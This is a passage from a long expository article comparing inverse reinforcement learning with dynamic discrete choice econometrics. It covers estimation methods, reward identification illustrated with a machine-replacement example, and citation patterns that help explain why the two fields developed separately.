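The simulations also show that preference shocks can resolve basic ambiguities in IRL. Ng and Russell's conditions could not rule out a reward of zero everywhere. With Gumbel shocks, zero rewards would make people choose each action equally often, so unequal choice frequencies would rule this out. How often people choose the second-best option also reveals how much worse it is than the best. This argument is easier to support in simulations, where the researcher knows how the choices arose. With real data, the reliability of the inferred rewards depends on how well the assumed shocks match the real ones.

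### Estimation without transition probabilities

Hotz and Miller avoided solving the model repeatedly, but they still needed the transition probabilities to calculate the discounted total of each feature. These probabilities are hard to estimate if the state has many continuous variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) avoided estimating them by using temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. Rawat and Rust describe how it works.

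Suppose someone takes action *a* in state *s* and then action *a′* in state *s′*. If *F* is the discounted total of a feature *f*, then on average *F*(*s*, *a*) should equal *f*(*s*, *a*) + β*F*(*s′*, *a′*). Adusumilli and Eckardt write *F* as a weighted sum of known functions of the state and action. They choose the weights so that the difference between the two sides is uncorrelated with each of those functions. This requires solving one set of linear equations and uses the data only as pairs of consecutive observations. They estimate the discounted total of the shocks in the same way and then find the reward parameters by maximum likelihood, as in Hotz and Miller's method.

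Errors in these totals would carry over into the estimated rewards, so Adusumilli and Eckardt adjust the likelihood equations so that small errors have almost no effect on the estimates. For rewards that are not linear in the parameters, or states with very many dimensions, they propose a slower version that solves a series of prediction problems instead.

Their method is less precise than NFXP or pseudo-likelihood when the researcher knows the correct form of the transition probabilities, because it does not use that knowledge. They argue that their method becomes more precise than the older ones as the transition model becomes richer, since the older methods then have more to estimate. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no method can be more precise than theirs in large samples when the transition probabilities are unknown.

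Other econometricians keep the transition probabilities but use flexible approximations for the values. Luo and Sang (2024) choose the reward parameters and an approximate value function together. They maximise the log-likelihood minus a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equation, so they never need to solve the equation exactly. Nguyen (2025) combines a similar penalty with pseudo-likelihood and uses a neural network for the approximation.

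Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) use neural networks and also do without transition probabilities. Their method, GLADIUS, has to overcome a problem that arises when the next state is uncertain. In the example of the driver's shortcut over the railway crossing, the next state is worth 0 or −10 with equal probability, so the correct value of the shortcut is −5. Each observed trip differs from that value by 5, so the average squared error is 25 even when the value is right. A program that only minimises squared errors can lower that figure by wrongly making the two outcomes look more alike.

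GLADIUS avoids this by training a second network to predict the average value of the next state. In the example, that network predicts −5 and has an average squared error of 25, which is the part due to chance. Subtracting it leaves zero, as it should. In general, with V as the value of the next state,

(error in the Bellman equation)² = (observed error)² − β² × (variance of V),

where each term is an average. The reward is then Q minus β times the second network's prediction. As in Hotz and Miller's approach, the researcher has to know the reward of one action in every state to fix the level of the others.

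Kang and his co-authors proved that the method converges to the correct answer, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of training steps and the number of observations. Rawat and Rust call this the first such guarantee for a method that minimises squared errors in the Bellman equation. The guarantee holds only if the networks can represent the true values. Tests of this machine learning method included the standard test case of econometrics (Rust's bus engine problem) and a version of it with a very large number of states.

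### Readers who can stop at any chapter

Lee and colleagues (2026) applied an IRL method to an economic question, the pricing of serialised fiction. A reader who reaches the end of an episode decides whether to pay for the next one, partly because of what may follow later. The text of a chapter has far too many dimensions for a table of states, so they used adversarial IRL, in which a neural network learns to tell real choices from simulated ones. According to Rawat and Rust, the network's score for a choice has the form

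f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + βh(s′) − h(s),

where g should be the reward and h the value of being in a state. The original method guarantees this separation only if outcomes are certain and the reward does not depend on the action. Neither condition suits a reader who pays to continue. Otherwise a change in h can offset a change in g, and the network can't tell whether people bought a chapter for its own sake or for the sake of later ones.

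Lee and colleagues solve the problem by using the reader's option to quit. They set the reward for quitting to zero, and quitting ends the process, so its score is −h(s). This gives h in every state, and subtracting the h terms from the score for reading gives the reward for reading.

Hotz and Miller had used sterilisation in the same way, as an irreversible choice from which they could infer the value of keeping one's options open. If 10% of readers quit at a certain point, being at that point is worth −log 0.1, or about 2.3, more than quitting. If 1% quit, it is worth about 4.6 more.

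Lee and colleagues used the estimated rewards to simulate other pricing policies and allowed for lasting differences between readers. They found that free access can help readers who are willing to pay get through weak episodes and buy more later. Charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free raised revenue in the simulations. The results depend on the assumption that quitting is worth the same to every reader, which may not hold if readers have different alternatives to reading.

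### Standard errors and a joint survey

Most IRL methods estimate the reward but give no reliable measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Econometricians have long reported standard errors, but usually for models with a few parameters and a fixed functional form. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus developed a method for measuring uncertainty in flexible versions of both IRL and dynamic discrete choice models.

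The method estimates quantities calculated from the reward, such as the value of a policy. Machine learning estimates of a reward are often slightly biased because the algorithm smooths over details that can't be determined from the data. This bias may be harmless for prediction, but it can make a confidence interval miss the true value far more often than it should. Van der Laan and his co-authors correct for the bias and obtain estimates that are as precise as the assumptions allow. They could analyze maximum entropy IRL and Gumbel-shock DDC models together because both have the same softmax rule.

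In August 2026 the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Economics and Finance* published the survey by Rawat and Rust, which covers both literatures in one notation. Rust had written the bus engine paper 39 years earlier. The survey describes Ziebart's maximum causal entropy model as "nearly isomorphic" to a DDC model with additive, conditionally independent Gumbel shocks. It highlights estimators that combine temporal difference learning with the two-step methods of econometrics as a promising way to bring the fields together.

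## Cross-citation and results proved twice

Researchers who read each other's work usually cite it, so reference lists give a rough record of contact between the two fields. Machine learning researchers modelled drivers' routes without citing the economists who had modelled travel choices, and the papers that connect the two fields seldom cite one another. Both fields also proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's rewards.

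### What the papers cite

Ziebart and colleagues cited no economics or transport research in their 2008 paper. They had good reason to cite it, since they wanted to recover what they called taxi drivers' utility function, and McFadden had developed the logit model for travel choices 35 years earlier. Ten of their 11 references are to machine learning and other branches of computing, and the eleventh is Jaynes's 1957 article on maximum entropy. They reviewed three earlier systems for modeling route choice, all from computer science.

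The abstract of Ziebart's 2010 thesis names the game theorist Robert Aumann, whose 1974 work gave conditions for rational play among several people. Economics therefore influenced the thesis somewhat, through game theory. The abstract doesn't name Rust, but this means little because an abstract has room for only a few names.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Saurabh Arora and Prashant Doshi, opens with a list of the research communities that IRL had attracted: artificial intelligence, psychology, control theory and machine learning. The list omits economics, although Rust had published his bus study 31 years earlier.

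*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2021 paper by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, draws more on economics. They trace the inverse problem from Kalman's 1964 work on control to two economic studies of the 1970s, by Keeney and Raiffa on ranking outcomes and by Sargent on firms' demand for labour. They also quote Lucas's critique, which motivated structural econometrics, to explain why a researcher might need the true reward. But they cite neither Rust nor Hotz and Miller, and the only later economic work they cite is a 2002 article by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar.

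| Work | Written from | Works cited from the other field | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | Machine learning | None of 11 references | – |
| Abstract of Ziebart's thesis, 2010 | Machine learning | Aumann | Rational play in games |
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | Mathematics and machine learning | 4 of 29 references | History, motivation and a related theorem |
| Sanghvi and colleagues, 2021 | Machine learning | 11 of 26 references | Three estimators and their background |
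| O'Briant, 2024 | Economics | Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and others | Algorithms to compare with Rust's |
| Rawat and Rust, 2026 | Economics | Most of the main IRL papers | A joint survey |

### How the joining papers cite one another

Between 2015 and 2021, five papers connected DDC models with IRL. Their lead authors were Ermon, Sharma, Mai, Sanghvi and Pitombeira-Neto. The table shows which of these papers appear in the reference lists of three works on the connection.

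| Reference list | Ermon, 2015 | Sharma, 2017 | Mai, 2019 | Sanghvi, 2021 | Pitombeira-Neto, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghvi and colleagues, 2021 | No | Yes | No | – | – |
| Kang, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Rawat and Rust, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Each list contains a different one of the five papers. O'Briant adds a fourth version of the history, writing in 2024 that only Sanghvi and colleagues had previously tried to connect the two fields. A reader who followed the references from any one of these works would have a very incomplete account of who had made the connection.

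The 2015 paper is the most important omission because it contains a proof of the connection. Sanghvi and colleagues did not cite it when they claimed to be first. Rawat and Rust did not cite it either, though they cite two later papers Ermon co-wrote.

A missing citation does not always mean that a researcher was unaware of the work. Kang's lecture note proves that DDC and maximum entropy IRL are equivalent, but it lists nothing by Ziebart and credits the entropy model to papers from 2016 and 2017. Yet the note uses Ziebart's term "maximum causal entropy", so Kang had surely come across the idea. Sanghvi and colleagues do not list the paper in which Ng and Russell introduced the first IRL algorithms, though they had almost certainly heard of it. Lack of space may explain some omissions. Ziebart and colleagues say in a footnote that they have no room to explain one of their own methods fully.

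A citation does not show that the cited work had any influence. Sanghvi and colleagues cite Miller, Pakes and Wolpin in their introduction as evidence that economists had studied the problem, but include none of those three methods in their comparison. They did implement and test Hotz and Miller's estimator, which is much better evidence of use. They also thank Robert Miller, Hotz's co-author, for his support early in the work, which a reader could not learn from the reference list.

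### One policy, many rewards

Even unlimited data on behaviour would not determine the reward function. Econometricians call this a failure of identification. Rawat and Rust credit the finding to three works from econometrics (Hotz and Miller's 1993 article, Rust's 1994 handbook chapter, and Magnac and Thesmar's article) and one from machine learning (Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper on "reward shaping").

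Suppose that we know the discount factor β and the transition probabilities, and that the shocks have scale 1. Take any reward function r, and let h(s) be any function of the state. The reward function

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

leads to exactly the same choice probabilities as r. Kang proves this in a few steps, which look like this in the notation used here:

1. Guess that the new choice-specific values are Q(s, a) − h(s).
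2. Lowering every Q in a state by the same amount lowers their log-sum by that amount, so the new value of the state is V(s) − h(s).
3. Substitute this into the soft Bellman equation. The terms in h(s′) cancel, leaving Q(s, a) − h(s), so the guess solves the equation. There is only one solution, so the guess is right.
4. The softmax rule depends only on differences between actions in the same state. Since h(s) is the same for every action, the probabilities do not change.

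No other reward functions give the same behaviour. The softmax rule implies that log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so any reward that explains the policy must satisfy

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that, whatever values we choose for V, the formula gives exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy. Two reward functions that explain the same policy therefore differ only through their values of V, and their difference has the form of the h terms above.

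The number of undetermined quantities equals the number of states. Rust's bus model has 90 mileage cells and two actions. If he had left the monthly reward unrestricted, he would have had to estimate 180 rewards from only 90 independent choice probabilities. By assuming that costs rise in a straight line with mileage, he reduced the 180 unknowns to two.

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s). A person with this reward gains nothing from looking ahead, because every future state has the same value, but still makes the same choices as the far-sighted person in the data. We can construct such a reward for any policy and any discount factor, which is why Rust could not estimate β without assumptions about costs.

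Kang shows that adversarial IRL has the same limit. If training succeeds perfectly and outcomes are certain, the network's score for a transition equals log π(a | s). Hotz and Miller's estimator starts from the same logarithms. Splitting the score into present rewards and future values requires further assumptions.

The ambiguity also makes methods harder to test, because an estimated reward may differ greatly from the true one and still lead to the same behaviour. Comparing the numbers directly can therefore be misleading. Sanghvi and colleagues used a distance measure called EPIC, which ignores differences between rewards that always lead to the same optimal policy.

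### The same behaviour now, different behaviour later

In the earlier example, the manager's machine is either new or worn. A machine the manager keeps is worn next period, and a replacement is new next period. The discount factor is 0.5. If h(new) = 0 and h(worn) = −1, the formula turns the original rewards into a second set. For example, the reward for keeping a new machine becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0 = −0.5.

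| Action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new machine | 0 | −0.5 |
| Keep a worn machine | −1 | −0.5 |
| Replace a new machine | −2 | −2 |
| Replace a worn machine | −2 | −1 |

In the original reward function, wear makes the machine more expensive to run, and a replacement always costs 2. In the alternative, wear does not affect running costs, but the supplier gives a discount to customers who trade in a worn machine. Both imply that the manager replaces 16.5% of new machines and 34.9% of worn ones, so we could not tell which is right from any record of the manager's choices.

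Now suppose the supplier begins to treat its machines with a coating that stops them wearing out. A new machine stays new, while a worn one stays worn until the manager replaces it. The rewards are as before and only the transitions have changed. Solving the soft Bellman equation again gives these probabilities of replacement:

| Machine | Before the coating, either reward | After, original reward | After, alternative reward |
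|---|---|---|---|
| New | 16.5% | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| Worn | 34.9% | 40.4% | 33.2% |

The two forecasts move in opposite directions. Under the original rewards, the coating makes a new machine more valuable because the machine will never become expensive to run, so the manager has more reason to replace a worn one. Under the alternative rewards, a worn machine brings the discount. The coating rules out that future discount, which makes a new machine less valuable.

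Rawat and Rust describe a similar failure in a simulated four-legged robot that Fu and his colleagues trained to walk. They then disabled two of the robot's legs, which changed how its actions affected its movement. The robot failed completely with generative adversarial imitation learning, whose learned signal depends on the original transitions. It developed a new crawling gait with adversarial IRL, which tries to separate the reward from those transitions.

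Some forecasts are the same under either reward function. Suppose the coating never appears but the price of a replacement falls by 0.5. We then add 0.5 to the reward for replacing in both columns of the first table. The two reward functions still differ by the same h terms, and the transitions have not changed, so both give the same forecast. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who find classes of counterfactuals that are robust in this way.

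Rust's forecast of engine demand also changed only a price, so he did not need to know every reward. He did need to convert the price change from dollars into the units of the shocks. To do this he used the estimated replacement cost, which depended on his assumptions about the reward function.

### Reward shaping in 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell's result is about reward shaping, in which an engineer gives a learning program extra rewards as hints but wants to avoid changing the best policy. Their extra reward for a move from s to s′, βh(s′) − h(s), differs slightly from r_h(s, a) because it depends on the state the program actually reaches, whereas r_h(s, a) averages over the states it might reach.

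This difference determines whether the alternative rewards still lead to the original behavior when the transitions change. Suppose we give the manager the alternative rewards in their 1999 form. Before the coating, a new machine becomes worn if the manager keeps it, which adds 0.5 × (−1) to the original reward of 0. After the coating, the machine stays new and the addition is zero. The reward adjusts to the new transition, so the manager behaves exactly as under the original rewards.

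As Cao and colleagues point out, the 1999 shaping rule leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP. An econometrician who estimates r(s, a) from behaviour in a single environment can't rely on that guarantee, because the estimate may contain an average over that environment's transitions.

The 1999 paper also dealt with people or programs that always take the best action. In a given environment, the zero and rescaled rewards that Ng and Russell had to contend with also explain such behaviour, so shaping does not describe all the rewards that do. When choices follow the softmax rule, their frequencies rule out the zero and rescaled rewards, and the rewards that remain differ only by the h terms.

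### Assumptions that determine the reward

Econometricians commonly assume they know the reward for one action in every state. Kang calls this action the anchor action and credits the approach to Magnac and Thesmar. If we know replacing the machine has a reward of −2 in both states, we can recover the other rewards as follows.

1. For the anchor action, the softmax rule gives V(s) = r(s, anchor) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, anchor) V(s′) − log π(anchor | s). Only V is unknown, and the equations are linear. For a new machine, V(new) = −2 + 0.5 V(new) + 1.804, so V(new) is about −0.39. The value of a worn machine is then about −1.14.
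2. Calculate Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) for the other action.
3. Subtract the discounted value of the next state from Q. This gives rewards of 0 for keeping a new machine and −1 for keeping a worn one, as in the original.

The answer depends on the anchor. An analyst who instead assumed that keeping the machine always has a reward of −0.5 would recover the alternative rewards and make the opposite forecast about the coating. Both analysts would fit the manager's past choices perfectly.

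Kang treats this assumption as a normalisation that does not restrict the preferences the model can represent, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong forecasts. The machine example supports their warning. The anchor does not limit which behaviour the model can fit, but it affects what the model predicts when the transitions change.

Some errors in the anchor are harmless. If the true reward for replacement is −2 in both states and the analyst sets it to 0, every estimated reward rises by 2 and no forecast changes. An error is harmful when the true reward for the anchor action varies between states and the analyst assumes that it doesn't.

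Kang illustrates the anchor with Rust's bus model, treating the cost of a new engine as if the researcher had set it in advance. Rust actually estimated that cost from Zurcher's decisions. He assumed only that it was the same at every mileage, which is the part of the assumption that affects forecasts. The constant cost would have been wrong if, for example, old engines had been worth much less as scrap than newer ones.

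Machine learning researchers have often assumed instead that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. Cao and colleagues work out when this assumption is enough to identify the reward from behaviour. Suppose a factory alternates between day and night shifts whatever its manager does. Adding an amount c to the reward in every day shift and subtracting c/β in every night shift would not change the manager's decisions, so behaviour cannot reveal how the manager values day against night. Fu and colleagues had given a condition to rule out such cases, but Cao and colleagues found that it did not state precisely what the available actions must be able to do. A reward that depends only on the state is also unsuitable for many economic problems, including the machine example, where replacement itself costs money.

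More varied data can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines the reward, up to a constant, if researchers observe people with the same rewards under two discount factors or two sufficiently different sets of transitions. The coating provides such a comparison. If the manager replaces 40.4% of worn machines after the coating is introduced, the original rewards fit and the alternative ones don't. But if the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated probabilities can lead to large errors in the rewards.

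A deadline can also help tell the two sets of rewards apart. Suppose that the factory will close on a known date and the machine will then be worthless. In the last period the manager has no future to consider, so choices depend only on immediate rewards. Under the original rewards, the manager replaces 11.9% of new machines and 26.9% of worn ones in that period, compared with 18.2% and 37.8% under the alternative rewards. Choices in earlier periods then reveal how rewards compare between states.

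Kim and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind for problems in which each action has only one possible outcome and nothing has any value after the deadline. Cao and colleagues extended it to random outcomes and to any known final value. Both results require rewards that stay the same over time, and Cao and colleagues' result also requires actions that affect the future in sufficiently varied ways.

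### Who credited the earlier proofs

The later papers on identification cite the earlier ones more consistently than the joining papers cite each other.

| Reference list | Hotz and Miller, 1993 | Rust, 1994 | Ng and colleagues, 1999 | Magnac and Thesmar, 2002 | Kim and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kang, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
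| Rawat and Rust, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cao and colleagues say that Magnac and Thesmar reached a similar result with "a different randomization of strategies". The difference is that DDC models use hidden shocks where Cao and colleagues used entropy. The two are equivalent if the shocks are Gumbel, so a theorem about which rewards produce a given set of probabilities in one must also hold in the other. Kang treats the two results as one theorem and credits both papers. On that reading, econometricians had the central result 19 years before Cao and colleagues proved it for entropy models.

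Cao and colleagues went further than Magnac and Thesmar with their results on pairs of environments and on deadlines. They present one of the deadline results as an answer to a concern in a particular section of Magnac and Thesmar's article, which is good evidence that they had read it closely and built on it.

Researchers also duplicate work within a single field. Kim and colleagues published what Cao and colleagues call a "closely related analysis" after Cao's preprint appeared. Both papers came out at machine learning conferences in 2021.

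## Why the literatures stayed apart

Researchers who know both fields agree that the two developed with little knowledge of each other. Yu (2021), in *Understanding Dynamics of Travel Behavior with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that economists and artificial intelligence researchers "rarely reference each other". Three years later, O'Briant wrote that the two literatures had "developed largely in parallel". Both described the separation without trying to explain it.

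Four causes seem plausible: separate places to publish, different words for the same things, different goals, and a disagreement about what random behaviour means. Statistics exist only for the first, and they cover whole disciplines rather than these two literatures. The researchers' papers confirm the other three differences, but we have to infer whether these stopped anyone from reading the other field's work.

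### Journals and conferences

Leading economics journals take a long time to accept papers. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2021), in *Publishing Economics*, found that articles published in five of them in 2012 and 2013 took slightly more than two years, on average, to go from submission to acceptance. The average was slightly more than one year at three journals in political science and psychology, and six months at *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Times had hardly changed by 2020.

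Much of the delay comes from revisions. At three of the economics journals, the median paper went through three rounds. For the slowest tenth of papers, authors spent 26 months revising and journals spent 18 months reviewing. In *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, Ellison found that publication had slowed dramatically over three decades, partly because journals asked for more extensive revisions, but he could not explain most of the change.

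Slow economics journals are a poor explanation for the original separation. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which usually decide on papers within a few months because the meeting date is fixed. But Rust's bus study had been in print for 13 years when Ng and Russell published their first algorithms, and Hotz and Miller's estimator had been in print for 15 years when Ziebart and colleagues modelled taxi routes. Economists also circulate working papers long before publication. Kang cites a 2019 version of Adusumilli and Eckardt's estimator, which the *Review of Economic Studies* did not publish until 2025.

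Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues counted citations between 17 disciplines from 1970 to 2015 in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?* (2017). Computer scientists cited almost no economics before 1990, and in the 2000s only about 1% of their citations went to economics. In operations research, which deals with problems such as scheduling and maintaining fleets, the share rose to about 13%.

Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper had 11 references, none of them to economics, which was typical of computer science. If 1% of references in computer science are to economics, a random list of 11 has about a 90% chance of containing none. At the rate for operations research, the chance would be about 22%. The comparison is rough, since nobody picks references at random and a paper on route choice has more reason than most to cite economics.

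Angrist and colleagues found that computer scientists who cited economics cited mainly microeconomics and economic theory, whereas statisticians cited econometrics. The abstract of Ziebart's thesis, for example, draws on Aumann's game theory for its economics. A computer scientist could have followed game theory closely for years without coming across Rust's estimator.

These counts cover only journals. Angrist and colleagues left out most of engineering because engineers rely heavily on conference proceedings, and the study's database indexes the references in proceedings only from 1999. The counts therefore omit the main IRL papers by Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Ziebart and colleagues, which were all published at conferences.

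Economists may also have paid too little attention to other fields. Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015), in *The Superiority of Economists*, used citation data to argue that economics is relatively insular. Angrist and colleagues partly disagree. In their data, economists cite other social sciences less than sociologists and political scientists do, but since about 1990 they have cited them more than psychologists have. Economists cite a group of seven subjects, including computer science and statistics, about as often as psychologists and anthropologists do.

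Economists were slow to notice IRL. Among the earlier surveys for economists that Rawat lists, the first to compare IRL with structural estimation dates from 2020, 20 years after Ng and Russell's paper. Insularity could explain this delay, but not why machine learning researchers, who came to the problem second, missed the work economists had already published.

Rust's theoretical paper is the best evidence that publishing in another field's journal did not ensure that researchers in that field would notice the work. It appeared in a journal for control theorists, yet Todorov, who reached a similar recursion through his own control problems, later wrote that this part of his work had no precursors.

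### Two vocabularies

Kang writes that the two literatures have studied almost the same structure with "completely different vocabularies". The table translates the main terms.

| Econometrics | Machine learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flow utility | Reward | What the chooser gets now from an action |
| Conditional choice probability (CCP) | Policy | The probability of each action in each state |
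| Emax, or expected maximum | Soft value | The average value of the best action before the chooser sees the shocks |
| Logarithm of the CCP, times σ | Advantage | An action's value minus the value of the state |
| Normalisation | Anchor action | An action whose reward the analyst assumes |
| Structural estimation | Inverse reinforcement learning | Inferring rewards from behaviour |
| Reduced-form model | Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning | Describing behaviour without inferring rewards |

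A search for the name of one field would not have led to the other. The founding works on the economic side are Rust's two papers and Hotz and Miller's article. Their main titles share only one significant word, "maximum", with those of the first machine learning papers by Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Ziebart and colleagues. The word is part of "maximum likelihood" in economics and "maximum entropy" in machine learning.

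Some words are misleading because the two fields use them differently. A machine learning researcher who searched the economics literature for "policy" would find articles about taxes and regulations. In reinforcement learning, "control" means finding the best policy, but to an econometrician it suggests adding control variables to a regression. Rawat points out that "model" is also misleading. To an econometrician it means a set of restrictions that data could contradict, while to a reinforcement learning researcher it means a simulator that a program can run.

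The fields classify the same method differently. Rawat and Rust explain that machine learning researchers call a method "model-free" if it uses recorded transitions without estimating their probabilities. Econometricians often call methods that use historical data "model-based", because the researcher could estimate the probabilities from those data.

A search for the mathematics would have worked better. Both fields use "Markov decision" and "Bellman equation", and Aguirregabiria and Mira's 2002 article in *Econometrica* had the subtitle "A class of estimators for discrete Markov decision models". A search for "Markov decision" and "estimators" could have found it, but a researcher would have had to suspect that somebody was already estimating such models to try that search.

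Differences in vocabulary explain the separation even less well for the taxi study, because Ziebart and colleagues used the economists' word "utility". A search for "route choice" and "utility" would have led them to the research that followed McFadden's.

The different vocabularies may also be a result of the separation, since researchers who don't read each other's work have no reason to agree on terms. The terms have begun to merge in recent years. Kang uses "anchor action", as do Rawat and Rust, for an assumption that econometricians had long called a normalisation.

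### Different goals

Economists wanted to know how people would respond to a new policy, whether it would make them better off, and how uncertain the answers were. Robotics researchers wanted machines that act well, and they turned to IRL because the reward for many tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, is hard to write down. Rawat and Rust take these examples from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

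The two groups also faced different constraints. Rawat notes that econometricians usually have to work with records of choices they did not arrange, so they worry about whether the data can distinguish one explanation from another. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had a simulator that can easily generate millions of trials, so they worry about whether the program will finish learning before the computing budget runs out.

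Each field had good reasons to overlook what the other did best. Rust's model had only 90 mileage cells, so he would have had little use for a neural network that could handle millions of states, and he could not have attached meaningful standard errors to its thousands of weights. For an economist, a method that reproduced Zurcher's decisions without estimating what an engine replacement cost him would have left out the main result.

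Engineers can test a controller by running it. Rawat and Rust cite Lu and colleagues (2023), who combined imitation with reinforcement learning and reduced a self-driving system's safety failures by 38% compared with imitation alone. Engineers can judge that result without standard errors for the weights in the reward function. Many of the engineers' problems were also too large for the economists' exact methods.

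The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same result. Remonda and colleagues (2021), also cited by Rawat and Rust, rewarded simulated drivers for fast lap times. The simulated drivers were as fast as human drivers but handled the controls in fundamentally different ways. An engineer who wants a fast car could be satisfied with this, but an economist would conclude that the human drivers weren't aiming only for fast lap times.

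Economists have their own way of testing a model. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a structural model using only the control group of a field experiment, then predicted how the treatment group would behave. Rawat and Rust report that the prediction was accurate. This kind of test checks whether the rewards remain valid under a new policy, which testing on more data from the old conditions cannot do.

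The goals were never completely separate, though. Ng and Russell's first reason for studying IRL was to model how people and animals learn. Researchers in both fields also wanted to avoid solving the decision problem repeatedly. They overlooked each other's work on this, even though Dvijotham and Todorov's shortcut resembles Hotz and Miller's.

Still, the timing of later citations suggests that different goals helped keep the fields apart. A car that learns its rewards from city driving may fail in the countryside if the estimates mix the driver's preferences with the way city traffic behaves. Economists call this an identification problem, and machine learning researchers took it up seriously around 2020. When Cao and colleagues worked on it in 2021, they cited Magnac and Thesmar's article from *Econometrica*.

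Economists, in turn, borrowed from machine learning when their data became too complex for their existing methods. Adusumilli and Eckardt used temporal difference learning to handle transition probabilities that are hard to estimate, and Lee and colleagues used adversarial IRL because their states included the text of whole chapters. In each case, the researchers read the other field's work once they had a problem it had already addressed. These are only a few examples, and none of the researchers has said they found the other literature this way.

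### What the randomness means

Econometricians explain random behaviour by missing data, whereas IRL researchers who follow Ziebart use randomness as a principle for building the model. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. In random utility theory, people care only about the rewards a policy brings. Once they see the shocks, they choose one action and have no reason to randomise.

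The objection applies to part of the machine learning literature. In Kang's statement of the entropy model, the expert receives a bonus for entropy, and Haarnoja and colleagues gave their robots such a bonus. In Ziebart's derivation, which follows Jaynes, it is the analyst who maximises entropy. The analyst knows the demonstrated totals and wants a prediction that assumes nothing more, so the entropy describes the analyst's ignorance, not the driver's tastes. Rawat and Rust themselves give this explanation when they describe Ziebart's method.

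This reply works well for predicting behaviour under the conditions in the data, but forecasts under new conditions are harder to justify. Jaynes's principle selects a prediction that fits known totals, but if a city closes a bridge, nobody yet knows the totals for the new road network. Researchers therefore keep the old reward weights and solve the model again. That makes sense only if the weights describe something lasting about the drivers, which the principle gives no reason to assume.

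Rust interpreted the shocks as events such as component failures and full service bays, which will presumably keep happening after the price of engines changes. This gave economists who wanted counterfactuals a practical reason to prefer shocks, apart from any dislike of entropy.

Information costs could be a compromise, but Matejka and McKay's model covers only a single choice. Rawat and Rust explain that a version for sequences of choices would have to include the person's beliefs in the state and update them after every period, which makes the problem much larger. They also cite Hoiles and colleagues (2020), who added a cost of attention to IRL and used the method to study commenting on YouTube.

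Other IRL researchers have modelled randomness as interference with the agent's choices, which O'Briant calls "wind shocks". With a wind coefficient of 0.7, an agent takes its best action 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the available actions, including the best. If there are five actions, it takes the best one 76% of the time and each of the others 6%, whether they are nearly as good or disastrous. Researchers therefore can't infer how bad a mistake is from how often the agent makes it, as they can with preference shocks.

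The different interpretations made it harder to see that the models matched, even for someone comparing them directly. Yu lists additive, conditionally independent Gumbel shocks as assumptions that Rust's model required and Ziebart's 2008 model did not. But the two models make the same predictions when outcomes are certain, so a researcher who finds the Gumbel assumption unrealistic gains nothing by switching. Yu reports that an IRL model fitted the moves of high-income and low-income households better than a DDC model did, but the improvement probably came from other differences between the two fitted models.

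The different interpretations alone need not have kept the fields apart. Transport researchers had the same disagreement about single choices, yet Anas proved the equivalence in 1983. Both schools of transport research were modelling the same trips and knew each other's work.

### Who made the connection

If the causes above mattered, the researchers who connected the two literatures should have been less affected by them. The table shows those researchers' main fields.

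| Work | Researchers' fields | Behaviour studied |
|---|---|---|
| Ermon and colleagues, 2015 | Computer science and agricultural economics | Herders' movements |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2017 | Robotics and economics | Simulated test problems |
| Mai and colleagues, 2019 | Transport and operations research | Taxi routes |
| Sanghvi and colleagues, 2021 | Robotics and economics | Simulated test problems |
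| Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues, 2021 | Engineering and computer science | Car trips past roadside sensors |
| Yu, 2021 | Civil engineering | Households moving home |
| O'Briant, 2024 | Economics | Simulated grids |
| Kang, 2026 | Business | None (a lecture note) |
| Rawat and Rust, 2026 | Economics | None (a survey) |

Collaboration was important early on because an economist on a team could recognise the other field's model under an unfamiliar name, which a keyword search could not do. Ermon, a computer scientist, studied the herders with a team that included the agricultural economist Christopher Barrett. Sharma and Kitani worked in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, and their co-author Groeger was an economist at the university's business school.

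Working near one another was also not enough to connect the two literatures. Robert Miller, who co-invented the CCP estimator, was a professor at Carnegie Mellon while Ziebart was developing maximum entropy IRL there. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper contains no sign of any contact. The connection appeared in a 2017 paper that roboticists wrote with an economist.

Business schools may have helped for a similar reason. Marketing researchers use econometric models of choice and have large data sets suited to machine learning. Kang, who works in a business school, gives the example of an analyst who wants to use customers' coupon and purchase histories to predict how they will respond to a new offer. That analyst needs counterfactuals, as an economist does, and may have far too many states for Rust's algorithm to handle.

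### Why transport researchers met both traditions

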